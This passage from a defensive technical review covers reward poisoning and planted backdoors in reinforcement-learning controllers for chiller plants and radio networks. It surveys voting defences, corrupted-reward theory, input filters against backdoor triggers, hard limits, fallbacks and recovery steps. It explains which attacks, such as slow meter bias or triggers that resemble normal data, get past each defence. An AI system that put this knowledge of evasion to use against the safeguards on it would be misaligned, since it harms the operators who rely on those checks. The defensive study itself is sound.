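2. Each group trains its own policy with a robust rule such as the median.
3. The controller asks every policy what to do and takes the most popular action. For continuous settings, it takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the proposed settings.

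A hostile site can corrupt only its own group's vote. If the winning action has v votes and the runner-up has w, up to (v − w)/2 hostile sites, rounded down, cannot change the result, with a slight adjustment for ties. A unanimous vote of five groups can therefore withstand two hostile sites, but a three-to-two vote can withstand none.

For continuous settings, the controller's choice can move by at most

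2w(K − n)/(K − 2n)

where K is the number of groups, n is the number of hostile sites and w is now the largest distance between a clean policy's choice and the combined one. If the clean policies lie within 0.5° of the combined choice, two hostile sites among five groups can move it by up to 3°. The bound holds only when n is less than half of K.

Fang and colleagues tested 30 simulated sites in five groups. Nine of the sites were hostile, well beyond the maximum of two that the proof allows. In a pole-balancing task under attack, an existing robust rule scored 101.4 without the vote and 500 with it, the same as with no attack. Groups that used a plain average remained vulnerable, so the robust rule inside each group probably provided much of the protection.

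The voting method performed as well as ordinary federated learning when all sites were honest. In buildings, it could perform worse because each policy learns from only a fifth of the sites and data arrive slowly. A hospital among offices might also always be outvoted, even though its readings are correct. The researchers tested sites with different rewards, but created the differences by adding a little random noise.

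Fang and colleagues set aside reward manipulation as often impractical, but Ma and colleagues consider it easy, since an attacker could buy a device that takes part in the training and feed its sensors false signals. The second view fits energy control better, because tenants and contractors often have physical access to meters. The voting proof still applies, since it does not depend on how a group's policy became corrupted.

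Taking a median or a vote across sites does not help when all the sites depend on the same false input. If one price feed serves 30 buildings and swaps the day and night tariffs, all 30 learn to use power at the wrong time, and comparing them does not reveal the error. A shared error in the vendor's reward code has the same effect. The operator therefore has to count independent sources rather than buildings. The filter that Gunn and colleagues designed for microgrid pricing would also fail to remove an error common to all the records.

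### Why rewards alone are not enough

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that these failures have a common cause. In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function C_s can differ from state to state. It can represent an attacker, a broken sensor or a flaw in the reward formula.

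Suppose a learner observes a reward of 1 at one setpoint and 0 at another. These observations may be correct, or the meter may have swapped the two rewards. Both cases produce the same data. A learner that always chooses the first setpoint loses nothing if the observations are correct, but loses 1 per step if they are swapped. A learner that chooses by tossing a coin loses 0.5 per step on average in both cases.

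Everitt and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this in general. If every true reward function and every corruption function are possible, each learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst learner. The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true rewards are 1 − Ṙ and the observations are identical, so whatever a learner gains in one world it loses in the other. The two plants with identical readings in the discussion of audits are an example.

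Limiting the number of corrupt states does not protect a learner that relies on its own rewards. In some problems with at most two corrupt states, the learner can end up in the worst state permanently, even though it can reach every state and most states are reasonably good. This is true even of a learner that treats rewards only as evidence and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. With ten states at risk, it loses 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

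The difficulty is that an ordinary learner discovers the reward of a state only by visiting it, so nothing ever contradicts a falsely attractive state. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied *decoupled* feedback, in which the learner can observe the reward of one state from several others. If at most q of the observing states are corrupt, the learner can find the true reward in either of two situations:

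- It can observe the reward from a state that is known to be safe.
- It can observe the reward from more than 2q states, so that the honest observations outnumber the false ones.

With this information, the average regret falls to zero over time. The proof uses a learner that explores at random, so its time limit is loose. For ten states, three actions and an average of at most two steps between any two states, the limit is 648,000 steps, or more than six years at five-minute intervals. A planned series of measurements should be much faster.

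In a plant, independent instruments can serve as the observing states. The operator needs three instruments if one may be false, and five if two may be. The three could be the plant's power meter, a second meter on the same circuit and the chiller's heat balance. The learner still can't detect corruption that affects all the instruments consistently, so instruments that share a gateway count as one.

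The theorem assumes that honest sources agree exactly, which real instruments never do. With three instruments, one of them false, the middle reading always lies between the two honest ones, but an attacker can still exploit the gap between them. Suppose one honest meter reads exactly 104 kW, and the other honest source, a heat balance, varies around 104 kW with a standard deviation of 16 kW. If the false meter always reads very low, the middle reading is the lower of the two honest values, which averages 97.6 kW. This 6.4 kW error is larger than the 4 kW difference between the setpoints. If the operator averages 100 independent readings from each instrument before taking the middle value, the error shrinks to 0.6 kW.

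Everitt and colleagues also examined *quantilisation*, in which the learner chooses at random among the options that look good enough, instead of always taking the best-looking one. This can help when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If 20 settings have readings within 2 kW of the best and only one of those readings is false, the controller uses the false one 5% of the time. When the readings are correct, random choice loses up to 2 kW of savings. A tilted meter weakens the protection because it changes the readings at almost every setting.

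### A filter for planted behaviour in radio controllers

None of these training methods helps an operator who buys a finished controller with a backdoor. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for controllers that operators of open radio access networks can buy from outside vendors. The operator can't inspect or retrain the controller, so the filter changes the measurements before the controller receives them.

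The controller in the tests reads eight measurements, such as data rates and signal strength, over the last 20 steps, which gives 160 numbers. Because many of these rise and fall together, normal operation varies mostly along a few combined directions. The operator records clean operation and finds the 20 directions along which it varies most. A filter then keeps only the part of each new reading that lies along those directions, and raises an alarm if the part it removes is unusually large.

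For example, suppose two sensor readings normally rise and fall by equal amounts. The filter completely removes a trigger that raises one reading by 2 units and lowers the other by 2, because that change has no component in the direction of normal variation. A trigger that raises both by 2 passes unchanged because it looks like normal variation.

Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors using four published methods that corrupt training data, and tested them on recorded data from a radio-network emulator. The filter restored all of the lost performance when the trigger lay entirely outside the normal directions. When the trigger altered the measurements without that restriction, the results depended on how much of it lay outside those directions.

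| Backdoor method | Part of the trigger outside the normal directions | Performance recovered by the filter | Recovered by a neural network instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The neural network in the last column is an autoencoder trained on clean data to reconstruct normal measurements. It removed triggers that the simpler filter passed, but it takes longer to prepare. The simpler filter's alarm was little better than chance at detecting Q-Incept and TrojDRL. Another neural network identified every trigger, but an operator would need examples of a trigger to train it.

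Both filters need recordings that contain no trigger. When attacked readings made up 10% of the calibration data, the simple filter's recovery against unrestricted BadRL triggers fell from 99.9% to zero.

The drawbacks of filtering when there is no attack are hard to judge from these tests. With checks every five minutes, the alarm threshold alone would produce about three false alarms a day. More importantly, the controller had only two actions, and one of them was always right, so a filter could discard a lot of useful information without affecting the score. A cooling controller that sets 22 fans and valves might lose precision with the same filter.

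The filter also assumes that the controller behaves well on clean measurements. If the controller learned the wrong setpoint from a biased meter, it makes the mistake even on normal inputs, and the filter has no trigger to remove.

### Matching the method to the threat

| Threat | Method | What the operator needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible changes that force one policy | Worst-case planning | A model of the plant and an upper limit on the margin | A tilted meter, or a larger margin |
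| An intrusion that soon ends | Learner with a regret bound in C | An upper limit on C | A small permanent bias |
| Rare, random false readings | Trimmed mean | The share of false readings, at most a few per cent | False readings concentrated on one setting |
| Edited records in a log | Robust offline learning | Many records of every relevant setting | Edits to a rarely used setting |
| A few hostile sites | Medians and votes | A clear majority of clean groups | A false feed shared by all sites |
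| One false instrument | Comparison of independent sources | At least three instruments | Consistent errors in most of them |
| A backdoor in a purchased controller | Input filter | Clean recordings and a policy that is otherwise sound | A trigger that resembles normal operation |

Every method that relies on the plant's own reward channel fails when the meter has a slow, plausible bias. An operator who fears such a bias should spend money on independent instruments before buying a more robust algorithm. The other methods are better suited to short intrusions, scattered faults and hostile sites.

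The experiments described with these methods used small mazes, simulated robots, balancing and landing tasks, and recorded radio data. None involved a controller that minimises energy cost. Gunn and colleagues' filter for microgrid pricing comes closest, but they tested it only in simulation, on an agent that sets prices for profit.

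## Limiting and reversing the damage

A poisoned policy keeps running until an audit finds it, which can take weeks or months. In the meantime, only controls that don't depend on the reward can limit the loss. Most published controls of this kind protect comfort and equipment, and some do little to prevent wasted energy.

### Limits on the setpoint

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning controller that ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Regardless of what it learned, it could request chilled water only between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C) at one of the sites. In all, 59 rules constrained its actions. The building's own control system then checked each command and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

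*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar double check in Google's data centres. A program in the cloud tested its chosen actions against the operators' limits, and the on-site control system tested them again against its own. An intruder who edited the limits in the cloud would still be constrained by the local ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but these checks would work with any automatic controller.

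In the setpoint example, a hard limit 1 degree above the best setpoint stops the controller halfway to the false optimum and cuts the true loss from 4 kW to 1 kW. If the limit is c degrees above the best setpoint, the loss on that side can't exceed

(k/2)c²

however strongly the attacker tilts the meter. With twice the tilt, an unlimited controller would move 4 degrees and waste 16 kW, while the limited one would still waste 1 kW. The plant needs a lower limit too, because an attacker can tilt the meter the other way.

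The limit also makes the false meter harder to detect. At +1 degree the meter is wrong by 4 kW instead of 8, so the reference-meter audit takes 49 days instead of 13. The plant wastes about 1,180 kWh in that time, almost as much as the 1,250 kWh it would waste without the limit. The limit therefore works best with the more precise second meter, where it lengthens the audit from one day to two but cuts the waste from about 100 kWh to 50.

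Limits designed for comfort may not stop a poisoned controller from wasting heat. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a fixed rule prevented a home-heating controller from choosing any setpoint below 17 °C. This protected the occupants from cold, but only an upper limit can prevent a poisoned controller from making the house too warm.

A setpoint limit also relies on the accuracy of the sensor that the equipment uses to reach the setpoint. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, so the controller learned to request 47 °F to get 45 °F. The correction was useful, but someone who biased the chiller's sensor could change the water temperature without breaking a setpoint limit. The actual temperature can be checked with a separate thermometer.

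### When the best setpoint moves

A fixed limit wastes energy when changes in weather, load or equipment move the best setpoint beyond it. In the table, the limit stays 1 degree above the original best setpoint, and the shape of the cost curve doesn't change.

| Change in the best setpoint | Loss with the limit, accurate meter (kW) | Loss with the limit, tilted meter (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| −1° | 0 | 4 |
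| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| +1° | 0 | 0 |
| +2° | 1 | 1 |
| +3° | 4 | 4 |

Without a limit, the tilted meter causes 4 kW of waste in every row. If the best setpoint rises by 3 degrees, the limit itself causes the same 4 kW of waste, even when nobody is tampering. If the best setpoint falls by 1 degree, the limit no longer reduces the loss from the attack.

Gamble and Gao accepted the loss of some savings by deliberately keeping Google's system within a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured. Luo and colleagues found several times that the rules barred the learning controller from actions it would otherwise have chosen, even though the conventional controller had taken them. They worked with the plant's engineers to relax those rules.

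A controller may repeatedly reach its limit because it has found a real saving or because its reward has been poisoned. The operator should therefore test the setting beyond the limit with an independent meter before widening it. Limits can also vary with the season or the outdoor temperature, as long as the weather reading doesn't come from the reward channel.

### Limits on the rate of change

Ali and colleagues' system recommends valve movements of at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a chilled-water valve would need 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. Zhan and colleagues average each command with the previous four, which spreads a sudden change over 20 minutes.

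Restricting how fast a setpoint can move prevents sudden changes and gives staff time to react, but it doesn't limit the loss from a steady bias. A setpoint that can move by only 0.1 degree every five minutes can still rise by 2 degrees in 100 minutes, and the plant may then waste 4 kW for months.

Limits on switching can cap equipment wear, even if the reward ignores that wear. In Luo and colleagues' system, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so a false reward could cause at most 12 cycles a day.

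### A conventional controller as fallback

In Luo and colleagues' plants, the conventional controller ran by default, and the learning controller took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the learning controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or could find no permitted action. Staff could also take back control at any time, and the learning controller could not resume until someone flipped the switch again. Google's system also failed over automatically, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes.

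These automatic triggers respond to breached limits or missing commands. In the setpoint example, neither trigger would act, because the air can stay within its permitted range while the dashboard shows a saving. The operator therefore also needs a rule for switching to the fallback when an audit finds that a meter is giving false readings.

The conventional fallback controller may use more energy than the poisoned policy. Luo and colleagues' controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. If the learned policy in the setpoint example had saved as much before the attack, the conventional controller would draw 110 to 115 kW, compared with 104 kW under the poisoned policy. The operator should still switch, because nobody yet knows what else the intruder can change or whether the policy contains a backdoor. The fallback must not rely on the suspect readings. If it uses only temperatures,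 false power readings won't affect it, but false temperature readings can make both controllers act wrongly.

### Reviewing each update

If a controller updates itself without review, false readings from one day can affect its policy the next. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day on all the data collected so far. Before deploying a new model, they tested whether it had learned a few dozen known relationships, such as how energy use changes when the chiller setpoint moves by 0.5 °F.

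Such a test could expose the skewed meter. A poisoned model would predict that one degree of warming cuts power use by 3 kW, whereas an independent measurement would show that the warming raises power use by 1 kW. But Luo and colleagues derived the expected relationships partly from the plant's historical data, so a poisoned model can pass the test if those data are false.

Ali and colleagues' system trains a candidate policy each night, scores it on held-out data, and can restore an earlier version by copying a file. One score compares the candidate's predicted rewards with those in the log, so it can't detect false rewards in the log. Another counts how often the candidate departs from the current policy in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further in a warm room. This second score doesn't use the reward, but it depends on the temperature sensors.

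Reviewers should also compare each candidate with a fixed reference policy. If they compare it only with the previous night's policy, a drift of 0.1 degree a night may look negligible but adds up to 2 degrees in 20 nights.

### What to do after finding a false reward

1. Freeze learning. The operator stops live updates and cancels scheduled training, so that no more false rewards enter the policy.

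2. Switch to the fallback. The learned policy stays off until a person restores it.

3. Preserve the logs. Before anyone repairs the meter, staff copy the raw readings, reward code, settings, access records and every saved policy to storage that the plant's network can't alter. They also record the meter's scaling ratio and physical condition. Routine data cleaning has to stop, because it could delete the evidence.

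4. Date the start of the bias. Staff compare old readings with independent records and look for changes in settings, software or access. The tilted meter is hard to date because its error appears only as the controller leaves the old setpoint. A mismatch that appears in June may come from a change made in April. If the date remains uncertain, the safest assumption is that the bias began just after the last successful independent check.

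5. Discard or correct the affected data. If someone halved a scaling ratio, doubling the readings repairs them. If an independent meter was running, the operator can recalculate the rewards from its records. An imperfect correction can still help. If staff correct 3 of the 4 kW per degree in the setpoint example, the remaining tilt moves the controller by half a degree and wastes 0.25 kW. When the form of the error is unknown, the rewards have to go, but temperature records from sound sensors may still be useful.

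6. Retrain from a clean starting point. Ali and colleagues' nightly training penalises departures from the deployed policy, so it would hold a new policy close to a poisoned one. The operator should first restore a version from before the bias began. Their agent also reads its last twenty rewards, so its memory needs clearing or 100 minutes of accurate readings. Robust training methods can help if some false records may remain.

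7. Confirm the result by independent measurement before returning control. The new policy can first run without controlling anything, then control a few units while conventional controllers run the rest, as in Zhan and colleagues' trials. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned and conventional controllers, and excluded the two hours after each handover.

Step 5 can leave too little data for step 6, and the fallback's records may not adequately replace the lost data. Luo and colleagues had about ten times as many records from the conventional controller as from the learning one, but the conventional controller rarely varied its settings. Models trained on its records often failed to capture the effect of the actions, so the researchers trained on the learning controller's data alone. An operator who has discarded months of poisoned records may need to vary the settings deliberately,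 within the hard limits, to collect new records.

### Why repairing the meter may not be enough

Old false readings can keep affecting the controller's choices after the meter is repaired. Suppose a learner chooses between the old setpoint, which it has correctly recorded at 100 kW, and a setpoint 2 degrees higher. For 90 days the meter has shown 96 kW at the higher setpoint, where the plant really draws 104 kW. After the repair, the learner averages the new readings with the old ones. It keeps choosing the higher setpoint until the average passes 100 kW, which takes another 90 days and wastes about 8,600 kWh.

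A learner that gives recent rewards more weight can recover much faster. If each new reading moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the true value, the estimate rises from 96 kW to above 100 kW after seven readings. But this works only for settings the controller still uses.

The error lasts longer if the attacker made a good setting appear to draw too much power. Suppose the log holds 500 false readings of 105 kW for a setting that really draws 100 kW, and the controller now uses one that draws 104 kW. The controller needs more than 125 accurate readings of the abandoned setting to bring its average below 104 kW. If it tries that setting in 1% of its decisions, this takes about 43 days. If it has stopped exploring, it never collects those readings, and the false average remains.

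The overall exploration rate can be a misleading guide to how often a controller will retry a poisoned setting. Luo and colleagues' controller explored in 5% of its decisions, but it favoured actions that looked promising or uncertain. A setting with hundreds of consistently bad readings would look neither promising nor uncertain, so it might get few trials, and the operator may have to schedule them.

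### Recovery in the radio-slicing experiments

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulated a learner that recovered by itself. A radio base station divides its capacity into blocks and shares them among three slices, or groups of users: mobile broadband, urgent messages, and large numbers of simple devices. The learner earns reward for serving requests and loses it when a slice misses its service targets. An attacker jams up to five of the 11 blocks, so requests fail and the reward falls.

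After the jamming stopped, the learner's reward gradually returned to the level of a learner that had never been attacked. Broadband recovered fastest because the attacker had mostly left it alone. The paper plots the recovery but describes its length only as "nonnegligible".

In an earlier study of a similar attack, *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) measured recovery times of 1,038 to 2,086 time slots with 11 blocks, depending on how many blocks the attacker could jam. Each slot lasts 0.23 milliseconds, so recovery took about a quarter to half a second. They counted the learner as recovered when its average reward over the past 1,000 slots reached the normal level. Even an instant recovery would have taken about 1,000 slots to register, so relearning accounts for only part of the measured time.

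Recovery was possible because the jamming ended completely and the learner kept acting and updating on accurate rewards. A frozen policy would not recover. The task in the 2026 simulation also made recovery easier, because the three slices together needed only nine of the 11 blocks. The base station could therefore serve every request, and trying a jammed slice was no worse than leaving it unserved. A cooling controller has to choose between settings, and each trial of a bad one uses extra energy. At five-minute intervals, 1,038 to 2,086 decisions would take about four to seven days, but a plant could need far more.

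The jamming also differed from a false meter because the requests really failed and the reward recorded the failures correctly. The harm that remained after the jamming stopped came from the learner still expecting it.

Shi and colleagues also tested an automatic freeze, which stops learning when the average reward drops by 10%. The freeze shortened recovery when the attacker could jam at least three blocks. The tilted meter would never trigger it, because the reported cost falls and the reward rises. The attack that moves a plant from a 100 kW setting to a 104 kW setting might not trigger it either, because the lasting rise in reported cost is only 4%.
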